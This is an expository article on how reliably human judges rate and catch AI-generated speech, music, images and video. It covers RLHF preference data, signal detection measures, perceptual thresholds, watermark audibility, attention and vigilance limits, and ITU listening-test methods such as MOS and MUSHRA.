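# How reliable human judges are when they oversee AI speech, music, images and video

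## Human judges and the outputs they are asked to judge

People judge the speech, music, images and video that generative AI systems produce. A judge may score a clip or picture, choose between two versions, or apply a label such as "human" or "machine". Researchers cite these verdicts as evidence that one system is better than another, and companies train new systems on them. A bank clerk who hears a forged recording may be the only check on it. All of these uses treat the human judge as a measuring instrument, but judges can be inconsistent or make the same error repeatedly.

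### What the systems make

Synthetic speech comes in several forms. Text-to-speech systems read written words aloud. Voice conversion changes a recording of one speaker into the same words in another person's voice, and speech editing replaces or fills in part of a recording. Many recent systems can imitate a new voice from a sample a few seconds long. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) treats these tasks as closely related because the input varies but the output is always speech.

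Live voice assistants also have to listen. For *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of conversations with a "full-duplex" assistant, which can listen and speak at the same time, so its voice and the user's may overlap. Music generators compose a piece, with or without singing, from a written request, or prompt. Image and video generators also work from prompts, and some animate a still picture of a person.

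In all of these tasks, one input can have many good outputs. King's example is the sentence "I like apples". A speaker can stress any one of the three words, and the text doesn't show which. Averaging the three readings would produce something no person would say, just as averaging all of Picasso's paintings would not produce a good painting. Many modern generators therefore pick one output at random from the range they have learned, so repeating a request may give a different result.

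This leaves no reference copy for a program to compare the output with. Programs can still check parts of the output. For example, a speech recogniser can transcribe a synthetic voice and count the wrong words, which gives the word error rate. But *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a voice can get nearly every word right and still sound robotic. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025), a taxonomy of tests for speech models, lists naturalness among the qualities that only listeners can judge. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) argues that a paper on speech synthesis should either include a listening test or justify leaving it out, because the product's users are usually people.

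### Ranking, training and catching

Most published listening tests exist to rank systems. A research team that has built a new voice wants to show that it is better than older ones, and King observes that work without such a result is much harder to publish. In the Blizzard Challenge, a text-to-speech contest that began in 2005, teams build voices from common data and listeners rate them all in a single test. The listeners are mostly members of the public, since developers are biased judges of their own work. They usually score only how closely a voice resembles the speaker it imitates and its *naturalness*, meaning how much it sounds like a person speaking, not how clean the recording is. Music and image generators have public rankings in which visitors hear or see two outputs for the same prompt and vote.

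Judges also supply training data. The task can look the same to the judge, who compares two clips and picks one, but here the choice changes what a future system does. For *SpeechJudge*, a data set and reward model for speech, annotators compared 99,000 pairs of clips for naturalness and also judged whether the words were intelligible.

Catching bad outputs is a different kind of work. The output may be fake, wrong or harmful. A *deepfake*, as the term is used here, is synthetic material that somebody passes off as a genuine recording or photograph. King describes the naturalness of recent synthetic speech as a step change, because it can now deceive listeners where earlier synthetic speech could not. An output is wrong if, for example, a system pronounces "bass" like the fish in a sentence about a guitar, or a generated diagram carries a false label. Harmful outputs include pictures that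 break a platform's rules and dangerous advice from a voice assistant. The judge may be a content moderator, a journalist or anyone who answers the phone. Judges in a laboratory know that some of the clips are synthetic, but judges elsewhere often get no warning and seldom have a genuine version to compare with the suspect one.

### How feedback training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices to train a generator in three steps. People first compare outputs made for the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those picks. It gives each output a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer one output to the other. In the usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, an output with score *a* beats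 one with score *b* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. In the last step, the generator makes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the generator to raise its scores, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. No person has to hear or see these outputs, because the reward model replaces the judges. Whatever influenced the judges' choices, including noise, therefore carries over into the generator's training.

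Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to several fields, including economics, philosophy and optimal control. The method is appealing in practice because judging is much easier than producing, as Lambert argues in a course lecture on preference data. Someone who could not write a good answer can often still pick the better of two. The same is presumably true of songs, since nearly all listeners can choose between two but few can compose one. Image generators usually show several pictures and let the user pick.

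One variant of the three steps, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the generator directly from the pairs. *Implicit Preference Alignment for Human Image Animation* (2026) lists versions of it for image and video generators. A reward model is also useful without retraining the generator. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained one on about 17,500 pairs of music clips, drawn from public votes, paid comparisons and professional musicians' ratings. One use is to score several pieces that a generator has made for the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

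### Agreement and correctness

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same output agree. *Validity* is how well a judgment measures what the testers want to measure. Judgments can agree completely and still not measure that at all.

Human judges can agree perfectly with one another, and with their own earlier answers, and still give a worthless verdict on the system they are judging. For example, making a copy of a synthetic voice recording six decibels louder roughly doubles the height of the sound wave but leaves the words, the voice and the pauses unchanged. If twenty people were asked which clip had the better speech quality, and all twenty chose the louder one both now and a month later, their answers would be unanimous and consistent. But they would not show how good the system is, because the same system made both clips and did equally well each time.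 In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) built pairs of this kind to audit automated judges, which are AI models that rate speech in place of a person. They hold that loudness in such a pair is not valid evidence of better speech.

More judges would not have helped. Suppose that each person's score is the sum of the true quality, a bias that everyone shares, and a private error that differs from person to person. If the private errors are independent, averaging over *n* people shrinks them in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred judges leave a tenth of the private error of one. The shared bias comes through at full size. Large panels can thus give very precise figures for the wrong quantity. (The reverse case offers no comfort either: judges who answer at random are not measuring quality or anything else.)

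If the question is which clip they would rather hear at that moment, the twenty listeners answered it well by choosing the louder one. They were wrong only as judges of how well the system speaks. A judgment is valid only for a particular purpose, so a test with a vague question has no definite validity. King notes that testers usually leave naturalness undefined, so listeners supply their own meaning and are likely to confuse it with audio quality. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) presents four versions of the instruction. Three of them ask how human-like the speech sounds, how natural it sounds as native speech, and how natural it sounds as non-native speech. A clip with a foreign accent could deserve top marks on the first and third of these and poor marks on the second, with no listener making a mistake.

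Testers can check reliability fairly easily by running the test again, but checking validity requires an outside standard. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) uses the scores of expert listeners in controlled conditions as that standard. It counts an online test as valid if its scores correlate well with the experts' scores, and as repeatable if a second run gives the same scores. This is a sensible working rule, but the experts' scores may themselves be biased. If experts and the public both favor loud clips, for example, their scores will match even though both are inaccurate.

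### Questions with an answer and questions of taste

Some questions have factual answers, which are a better standard than expert opinion. For example, whoever prepared the test knows whether a clip came from a machine. In the *Audio Turing Test* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese text-to-speech, participants label each clip "Human", "Unclear" or "Machine". Every set of ten clips contains three traps: one deliberately flawed synthetic clip and two real recordings. The organisers discard a participant's answers for the set unless that person spots the flawed clip and at least one of the real voices. On questions like this, even a unanimous panel can be wrong, either by accepting a fake as real or by labelling a real recording as fake.

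The question "Which song is better?" has no answer key. Two listeners who disagree about a song may both be reporting their taste accurately. If so, a 60–40 split describes the audience's preferences and doesn't mean that 40% of listeners are wrong. Kim and colleagues build this into their reward model by treating preference as a probability across a population rather than a fixed quality of the piece. Judgments of taste can still be unreliable. Judges may answer at random, reverse themselves on a second hearing, or be swayed by something outside the question, such as the volume or which clip came last. The panel may also be a poor sample of the people who will listen to the music.

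When a panel splits evenly between two clips, the listeners may have heard no difference and guessed, or they may have heard a clear difference and disagreed about which clip they preferred. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a study of programs that clean up recorded speech, listeners say which version they would prefer for everyday listening and may also answer "No preference". That option helps to tell the two situations apart.

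Many real tasks mix factual questions and impressions on one form. The raters in Shen and colleagues' project scored intonation, pacing, expressiveness and overall human-likeness from 1 to 5, and marked mispronunciation as "present", "absent" or "not sure". Mispronunciation is mostly a matter of fact, given an agreed standard of pronunciation, but a rater from another region may mistake an accent for an error. Decisions about harm also mix fact and impression. A moderator can check whether a picture shows a weapon, but deciding whether it glorifies violence takes judgment, even with a written policy.

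When training a model, developers can directly reward correct answers that can be checked, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass a test. According to Lambert, they use preferences when there is no right answer. A preference vote is therefore a poor tool for a factual question, because a listener who picks the more pleasant of two spoken answers may pick the false one.

### How sound and pictures differ from text for a reviewer

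A reader can skim a page, reread a line, or set two paragraphs side by side, but a listener has to follow a recording as it plays. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), participants who judged spoken answers had to hear each clip to the end without skipping before they could replay it. Judges cannot usefully play two clips at once, so they compare the second with their memory of the first, and the order of the clips may influence the verdict.

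Judging synthetic speech can take many hours of listening. Shen and colleagues' main data set holds 6,579 synthetic dialogues with an average length of 49 seconds, and on average nearly seven people rated each one. Even if each rater played each dialogue only once, the listening would total more than 600 hours. Testers often use short, isolated sentences to reduce the demand on listeners, but King warns that this makes it much harder to notice a voice whose accent or identity drifts during an utterance.

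Recordings are also hard to search and to quote. A reviewer of text can search a million documents for a forbidden word and paste the offending line into a report. A reviewer of audio can do this only for the words, through a transcript. They can't search for an odd breath or a sneering tone, and to report one they have to give a timestamp and trust that a colleague will hear the same thing. A still picture is quicker to take in, but a reviewer who only glances at it can miss details such as a sixth finger at the edge of a crowd. Video has both problems, since it is hard to search and quote and details in the frame are easy to miss.

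Transcripts also leave out how words sound. The three readings of "I like apples" look identical on paper, as do a sincere apology and a sarcastic one, or a sentence in a stranger's voice and the same sentence in a copy of one's daughter's. An ordinary transcript of a live conversation loses even more, because it lists the speakers' words in turns and omits the timing, including who talked over whom, how long the assistant left a distressed caller in silence, and whether it broke in before the question was finished. A moderator who works from transcripts can catch a dangerous instruction but cannot tell that the assistant delivered it in a cloned voice.

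## What hearing, sight and attention let a judge notice

A judge learns more from listening to a recording than from reading a transcript, but only if the judge can hear the difference that matters. Some differences are too small for anyone to hear, and judges miss some large ones because they are listening or looking for something else.

### The smallest difference people can hear

Suppose a listener hears two tones and has to say which is higher. When the tones are almost identical, the listener is guessing and gets half the answers right. As the gap between them widens, the share of right answers climbs smoothly towards 100%. A graph of that share against the size of the gap is a *psychometric curve*. Because the curve rises smoothly, researchers have to choose what share of right answers, above the 50% expected from guessing, counts as detecting a difference. The *just-noticeable difference*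 is the smallest change that people detect at that rate. Some studies set the rate at about 71% and others at 76%, so their just-noticeable differences are only roughly comparable.

People can hear very small changes in pure tones. *Auditory Frequency and Intensity Discrimination Explained Using a Cortical Population Rate Code* (Micheyl, Schrater and Oxenham, 2013) cites benchmark values from earlier listening experiments. At 1,000 Hz, people notice a change in pitch of 1.68 Hz, or less than 0.2%, whereas neighbouring piano keys are about 6% apart. They notice a change in loudness of 1.22 decibels. The control listeners in *Dissociation of Detection and Discrimination of Pure Tones following Bilateral Lesions* needed slightly more, 1.6 to 1.7 decibels. The louder copy in the earlier example was boosted by six decibels, several times either loudness threshold, so a whole panel would hear the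 difference easily.

People can also hear very brief gaps in sound. In *80 Hz auditory steady state responses (ASSR) elicited by silent gaps*, Kadowaki, Morimoto and colleagues (2023) played half-second bursts of noise to 21 young adults, who had to pick which of three bursts contained a silent gap. The shortest gap they could detect averaged 2.76 milliseconds when the burst contained one gap, and about one millisecond when it contained forty. A faint flaw that recurs throughout a clip may therefore be audible even if a single instance would not be.

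These values come from simple sounds in good conditions, and they don't carry over exactly to other material. Under Weber's law, the just-noticeable difference is a fixed fraction of the starting level. Allen and Neely point out in *Modeling the relation between the intensity just-noticeable difference and loudness* that pure tones don't follow this law, so a loudness threshold measured at one volume is only a rough guide at another.

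Changes in sound are even harder to hear in speech. In *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises* (Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer, 2019), people with hearing loss listened for a boost to one band of frequencies in a steady noise, and in most bands they needed a boost of 2.8 decibels to notice it. *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* (Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer, 2019) used spoken sentences instead. The typical listener then needed between 6.3 and 9.6 decibels for a boost one octave wide, probably because the level of speech keeps changing. A judge of synthetic speech may therefore miss changes that they would notice in a steady sound.

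### Separating sensitivity from leaning

A judge's answers depend on bias as well as perception. In *Computational Characterization of Decision Making During Trans-saccadic Visual Perception*, people said whether a target on a screen had jumped forwards or backwards. The researchers used the psychometric curve to measure each person's bias as the jump size at which the person gave the two answers equally often. For an unbiased person, that size is zero. Someone who sees just as well but leans towards "backwards" may give that answer even after a small forward jump.

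Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell fakes from real clips from how readily the judge answers "fake". Suppose a moderator hears one clip at a time and labels it "fake" or "real". The theory assumes that each clip gives the moderator an impression of fakeness, which varies in strength. The strengths for real clips form a bell curve, and those for fakes form a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards. The moderator picks a cut-off and calls every clip above it fake. Because the curves overlap, every cut-off produces some errors.

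The calculation starts from two shares. The hit rate *H* is the share of fakes that the moderator calls fake, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of real clips that the moderator calls fake. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

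*Sensitivity* (*d′*) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. When it is zero, the moderator cannot tell fakes from real clips. The *criterion* (*c*) is the position of the cut-off. It is negative when the moderator is ready to answer "fake" and positive when the moderator is reluctant to.

For example, suppose a cautious moderator catches 40% of fakes and wrongly flags 15% of real clips, while a suspicious colleague catches 85% of fakes but wrongly flags 60% of real clips. Both have a *d′* of 0.78, and they differ only in *c*, which is 0.64 for the cautious moderator and −0.64 for the suspicious one. An employer who counted only the fakes caught would wrongly think the suspicious moderator more than twice as good. Asking the cautious moderator to "be more alert" might help them catch more fakes, but if only their cut-off moved, they would also wrongly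 flag more real clips.

When a judge has two versions side by side and knows that exactly one is fake, no cut-off is necessary. The judge simply picks the version that seems more fake. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1, so, if the errors are independent, the difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of √2. The average difference is *d′*. The judge is right whenever the difference comes out positive, so

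expected share correct = Φ(*d′*/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of *z* and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. The formula assumes a judge who doesn't favour the first or the second clip. A *d′* of 1 gives 76%, which matches the figure that Micheyl and colleagues state for their thresholds. A *d′* of 0.5 gives about 64%, and a *d′* of 0.2 gives about 56%.

An attentive and honest judge who is right 56% of the time is still wrong on more than four pairs in ten. It takes about 300 such answers for the margin of error to shrink to the judge's six-point lead over guessing. When the difference between two outputs is near the threshold of what a judge can notice, a preference label is therefore mostly noise.

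### Masking and inaudible watermarks

A sound that is easy to hear alone can become inaudible when another sound in the same pitch range plays at the same time. This effect, called *masking*, can also make a sound less clear without hiding it. Guest and Oxenham (2022) found in *Human discrimination and modeling of high-frequency complex tones* that listeners were worse at judging the pitch of one tone when other tones played with it.

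Some developers use masking to hide an audio watermark in synthetic speech, which labels it with a weak signal that a program can recognise later. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) describe one such system, AudioSeal, in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. During training, their software splits the speech and the watermark into bands of pitch and short slices of time, compares their loudness in each piece, and penalises the watermark most heavily where it stands out most from the speech. The resulting watermark is strongest where there is most sound to cover it.

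In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could detect AudioSeal's watermark and whether people could hear a difference in quality. On unaltered speech, the program found the watermark in 100% of marked clips, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. Twenty-six listeners compared original and watermarked clips in random order, on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equal quality. AudioSeal's average was −0.138, with a confidence interval of ±0.464, so the listeners as a group showed no clear preference for the originals.

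However, the interval is wide, from about −0.6 to 0.3, so the test cannot rule out a loss of half a point. A score near zero also doesn't prove that the clips sounded alike, because if listeners hear a difference but disagree about which version is better, their ratings can cancel out.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions*, used an ABX test, which measures whether listeners can hear a watermark rather than how they rate the sound quality. The listener hears A and B, one of them watermarked, and then has to say which of the two X repeats. If nobody can hear the watermark, about 50% of answers will be right. Their own watermark proved about as hard to hear as existing ones that add a signal to finished speech. But with 20 listeners and ten samples per watermark, each score rests on 200 answers and has a margin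 of error of about seven percentage points. The test is also hard, because listeners have to remember A and B while hearing X. On a standard model of the task, a listener with slight sensitivity to the watermark (a *d′* of 0.5) would get only about 53% right. A score near 50% is therefore good evidence that a watermark is faint, but weaker evidence that no one can hear it.

Some audio watermarks seem easier to hear than others. In a test where listeners rated several versions of a clip from 0 to 100 against a known original, San Roman and colleagues report 77.07 ± 6.35 for AudioSeal and 80.49 for the originals. In the same kind of test, the 12 valid participants in *XAttnMark* (2025) gave the originals about 95, AudioSeal about 91 and another watermark, TimbreWM, about 80. Listeners could apparently hear something wrong with TimbreWM. AudioSeal scored close to the originals in both tests,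 so a person listening for it would be a poor substitute for the detector.

### Looking without noticing

People can also miss things in pictures that are far above any threshold. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes a well-known experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in which viewers counted the passes in a basketball video. Many failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*.

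Professional image readers can also miss conspicuous things. Researchers at Harvard asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, which are small growths. In the last scan, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Recording where a reviewer looked, or for how long, therefore doesn't establish what the reviewer noticed.

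Judges can miss things that bear directly on their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed a person standing close to it. Radiologists who notice one abnormality are also less likely to notice others in the same image, according to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Similarly, a reviewer of generated pictures may well spot a sixth finger and move on without reading the false label beside it.

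Expertise only partly protects against inattentional blindness. Skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the video, and the four people who noticed the gorilla in the scans were all radiologists. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can also increase this blindness. Experts know where to look for the usual faults, which may not help much when a new generator makes unusual ones.

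People also miss differences between one picture and the next. *Detection of Appearing and Disappearing Objects in Complex Acoustic Scenes* explains that a sudden change in one part of a steady view draws the eye automatically. A blank screen between the old picture and the new one removes this cue, and viewers overlook changes they would otherwise have seen at once. The way a comparison tool switches between images can therefore matter a good deal. If the second version of an image replaces the first instantly, an altered patch seems to jump, but a flash of white while the file loads can hide the change.

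Listeners can also miss changes in what they hear, an effect called *change deafness*. *The impacts of training on change deafness and build-up* lists examples with speech, chords and everyday sounds, including scenes with as few as four sources. The cause is less settled. In *Did you hear that?*, Dickerson and Gaston (2014) attribute the effect more to similarity and uncertainty in the sounds than to limits of attention or memory. If they are right, a listener is especially likely to miss a change from one voice to a similar one.

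### Memory and playback time

A judge who hears two clips in turn also depends on memory. The raw trace of a sight decays after a few hundred milliseconds. The raw trace of a sound, or *echoic memory*, lasts about two to five seconds, according to research cited in *Bimodal Presentation Speeds up Auditory Processing and Slows Down Visual Processing*. But estimates differ widely, and *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* uses a figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds. *PPM-Decay* notes that later sounds also interfere with the trace.

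Laboratory tests of memory for sounds often leave three to five seconds between the two sounds, and Nees (2016), in *Have We Forgotten Auditory Sensory Memory?*, argues that listeners may still be using their raw sensory memory of the first sound after that gap. If a judge heard two dialogues as long as those that Shen and colleagues collected, that kind of memory of the first one's opening would have faded long before the second began. The judge would have only a general impression to compare, such as "a bit flat". This favours short excerpts for detecting fine differences in sound, even though they are worse for detecting a voice that drifts.

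Playback also limits how much people can check. San Roman and colleagues consider a platform that handles a billion clips a day, with a detector that wrongly flags one clip in a thousand. That leaves a million clips a day for manual review. Even at five seconds a clip, playing each one once would take about 1,400 hours, or six hours each for about 230 people, with no time to replay a clip or record a decision.

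### Long shifts

Those people would also get worse at the job as the day went on. In studies published in 1948 and later, the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching or listening for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

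Researchers still disagree about why tired listeners miss more signals. They may hear the signals less well, which lowers sensitivity (*d′*), or become more reluctant to report them, which raises the criterion (*c*). False alarms could distinguish these causes, because they become more common if sensitivity falls and rarer if the criterion rises. But many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms from the start, and *Beyond detection rate* explains that the two causes then cannot be separated.

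The experimental results are also mixed. Klein and Feltmate describe two research teams that applied the theory in 1963 and reached opposite conclusions. In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in a much broader range of tasks. More recently, researchers cited in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* have argued that much of the decline is a strategic change of criterion.

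Reviewers of synthetic speech compare each clip with their memory of how people normally sound. But clips of five seconds or more arrive slowly compared with the signals in these experiments, so Parasuraman's rule would predict a stricter criterion and little loss of hearing acuity. That prediction comes from work with flashes, tones and clock hands, and real clips are more varied and may hold attention better. Regular breaks and feedback make sense either way, since both reduced misses.

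### Ears, rooms and headphones

All of these limits vary between judges. Older adults are worse than younger ones at telling both pitches and loudness levels apart, which is why *Task-dependent effects of nicotine treatment on auditory performance* used those tasks. Age-related hearing loss usually begins with the highest pitches, so an older judge may not hear a faint hiss that annoys a younger one. *Verification of a Mobile Psychoacoustic Test System* gives 3 to 6 milliseconds as the normal range for the shortest gap in noise that listeners can detect, and notes that those with inner-ear damage do worse. Training can help listeners hear finer differences. In *Pitch discrimination is better for synthetic timbre than natural musical instrument timbres*, musicians could detect pitch differences about a fifth smaller than non-musicians could.

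Background noise, such as a fan or passing traffic, can mask the quiet flaws that a listening test is meant to reveal. Headphones block some of that noise, so researchers who run listening tests online commonly require them, but the researchers can't see whether participants wear them.

*An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch* (Milne, Bianco and colleagues, 2020) describes a check for headphone use that takes under three minutes. The listener hears three bursts of noise and has to say which contains a faint tone. Two of the bursts are identical in both ears. In the third, the sound wave for one ear is inverted within a narrow band around 600 Hz. Neither ear alone receives a tone, but the brain produces one by combining the two signals. Over loudspeakers, the signals mix in the air and the tone usually fades or disappears.

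To measure the test's accuracy, they recruited 100 people they trusted to switch between headphones and loudspeakers when told to. Most came through colleagues in hearing research. With a pass mark of six out of six, 81% passed on headphones and 20% passed on loudspeakers. In signal detection terms, the test's hit rate *H* is 81% and its false-alarm rate *F* is 20%, which gives a *d′* of about 1.7. On an older test, in which listeners pick the quietest of three tones, 70% passed on headphones and 31% on loudspeakers, for a *d′* of about 1.0.

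Milne and colleagues then gave both tests to 100 paid online participants, after stressing that headphones were compulsory. They estimated from the scores that about 40% were probably not wearing headphones, or had unsuitable equipment or a noisy room. If 40% of a group lacked proper headphones, screening with the new test would reduce their share to about 14% of those who passed. Adding a test based on beating tones lowers the pass rate on loudspeakers to about 7%, but it also rejects about 40% of people who are wearing headphones.

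Screening can also change who is on the panel. *Development of an adaptive test of musical scene analysis abilities* reports that people with severe hearing loss struggled with its new headphone test, and hearing-impaired participants did not have to pass it. A tester who requires everyone to pass will exclude some people with hearing loss along with the loudspeaker users, and the remaining panel will hear better than the public that uses the product.

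## How listening tests are run

Once testers have a panel with good enough hearing and headphones, they must decide what to play, what to ask and how to turn the answers into a score. Most follow or adapt standard procedures published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Engineers wrote these to measure how much a telephone line or a compression program damages a recording. *Evaluation of speech and speech synthesis*, a call for papers from the journal Computer Speech & Language, objects that these procedures measure transmission quality and not speech as such. The ITU plans to cover synthetic voices and spoken chatbots in a new standard, *Quality of speech generated with machine learning techniques* (2025), which has a target date of 2027.

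### Rating one clip at a time

In the most common test, a listener hears a single clip and grades it excellent (5), good (4), fair (3), poor (2) or bad (1). The average grade is the *mean opinion score*, or MOS. ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (P.800, 1996), which is still in force, sets out the laboratory procedure. ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (P.808, 2021) is the current standard for tests in which paid participants listen at home on their own equipment. Telephone engineers ask listeners to grade quality, while speech researchers more often ask about naturalness.

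A MOS test needs no original recording, which suits text-to-speech, but its grades are not tied to a fixed standard. One listener may grade a clip "good" and another "fair", and the other clips in the test can shift both grades. *MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023) cites researchers who repeated old Blizzard Challenge tests years later. The same voices scored lower, especially alongside newer ones, although their ranking held. A voice with a MOS of 4.2 in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one with 4.0 in another.

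### Comparing two versions

If an original recording exists, testers can play it before the processed version. The listener then grades the damage from 5 (inaudible) to 1 (very annoying). This works for telephone lines and watermarks but rarely for text-to-speech.

In a comparison test, the listener hears two unlabelled versions in random order and grades the second against the first, from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The testers reverse the sign of the grade wherever they had reversed the order, then average the grades to get the *comparison MOS*, or CMOS. "AB test" is a looser term. In some AB tests, listeners only choose the better version and the testers report the share of votes, but Camp and colleagues' AB tests used a seven-point scale like that of CMOS.

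A comparison removes some of the differences between listeners, because someone who never gives a grade above 3 can still say that B sounds better than A. But comparison scores are not interchangeable with MOS. An older sound-quality guide from ITU (2003), since replaced, warns that comparison grades and differences between five-point grades may give different results. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so testers often compare every system with one common version, such as a recording of a person.

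In an ABX test, listeners say whether X repeats A or B. The share of right answers shows whether they can hear a difference, but not which version is better or by how much. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more out of 20 right about 2% of the time. Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, include ABX among the tests that suit small differences. Li and colleagues used it for watermarks.

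### Tests with a hidden original

ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), or BS.1116, describes a test for damage so slight that listeners would miss it without tightly controlled conditions. The test combines detection with grading. The listener switches freely among three versions of an excerpt, labeled A, B and C. The listener knows that A is the original. B and C are the processed version and a second copy of the original, in random order. The listener grades both against A, from 5.0 (imperceptible) to 1.0 (very annoying), in steps of 0.1.

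Each score is the processed version's grade minus the hidden original's, so grades of 4.2 and 5.0 give a score of −0.8. A listener who mistakes the original for the processed version produces a positive score, and a guessing listener's scores average out near zero. ITU suggests running a statistical test on each listener's scores and dropping anyone whose average is not reliably below zero. It says that dropping people for disagreeing with the panel's average is "never justifiable".

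BS.1116 is demanding to run because the ITU calls for expert listeners only, a very quiet room, and sessions of no more than 30 minutes, separated by rests at least as long. Under these conditions, 20 listeners are often enough. The results describe what trained listeners can hear and don't estimate what the public would hear. If most of a panel fails the guessing check, that is evidence that the damage is hard to hear, and reporting only the scores of the few who passed would hide it.

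For more obvious damage, engineers use MUSHRA ("multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"). The standard is ITU's BS.1534, *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems*, and ITU still lists the October 2015 edition as in force. The listener gets the labelled original and up to 12 unlabelled versions, and rates each unlabelled version on a slider from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). The unlabelled versions include the output of each system being tested, a hidden copy of the original and two deliberately poor *anchors*. Testers make the anchors by removing everything above 3,500 Hz from one copy of the original and everything above 7,000 Hz from another, so both sound muffled. Excerpts last about ten seconds, and the listener can switch freely between versions. Each system's result is its average or median score.

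Switching directly between versions matters because two systems may each sound very different from the original but almost the same as each other. According to the ITU, listeners may miss the difference between the systems if they can compare each one only with the original. In a MUSHRA test, listeners tend to make a rough estimate first, then rank the versions, then set the scores.

The hidden original and the anchors are also used to check the listeners. The ITU excludes anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts, or the better anchor above 90 on more than 15%. When San Roman and colleagues tested the AudioSeal watermark, their listeners gave the originals an average score of about 80, which would be very unlikely from a panel that had passed this check.

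MUSHRA is poorly suited to very good synthetic voices. The ITU wants scores to fall between 20 and 80, and warns that a test may be invalid if most exceed 80. Listeners also judge every difference from the original recording, so a synthetic voice could lose points for stressing a different word in "I like apples", even if it sounded natural. Some researchers leave out the original and the anchors, but the ITU considers it a misuse to call such a test MUSHRA.

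### Training, order and online checks

In a MUSHRA test, every listener must first attend a training session with examples of the full range of damage. For BS.1116, ITU suggests training people in small groups so that they can discuss the faults they hear. Testers then randomise the order of the clips, because if everyone heard the same order, nobody could tell whether it or the damage had affected the grades. ITU also asks expert listeners to search for excerpts that strain each system, because easy material can make a flawed system sound perfect. ITU accepts a finding of "no difference" only if the testers can show that the test was sensitive enough to reveal one.

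Researchers who run listening tests online can't supervise the room, so software has to do more of the checking. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, describe a free program that runs tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. New participants take a hearing test and answer questions about their language and equipment. They also pick the better clip in each of four pairs, which is difficult in a noisy room, and a pass on this test lasts 30 minutes. Each batch of about 12 clips contains a trap question with an obvious right answer and a "gold" clip of known quality. The program discards ratings from people who fail a check, stop a clip early or give nearly the same grade to everything.

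Checking whether participants are wearing headphones is harder. In *Speech quality assessment in crowdsourcing* (2017), participants had to solve short sums whose digits moved between the left and right ears. Naderi and Cutler's program instead looks for a headset in the web browser's list of audio devices, and it found one in only about 40% of sessions.

To see which checks helped, Naderi and Cutler ran the same test on five days with different participants. They calculated how closely the five sets of scores matched, separately for ratings that passed and failed each check. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and values near 0 mean the sets have little in common. The match was 0.71 for ratings that passed the gold question and 0.06 for those that failed. For the room test, the figures were 0.69 and 0.45. They were about the same for the headset check (0.59 and 0.61), but that check missed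 so many headsets that the result is poor evidence about headphones. The groups also differed in size, and averages from a small group would vary more from day to day even if its members were just as careful.

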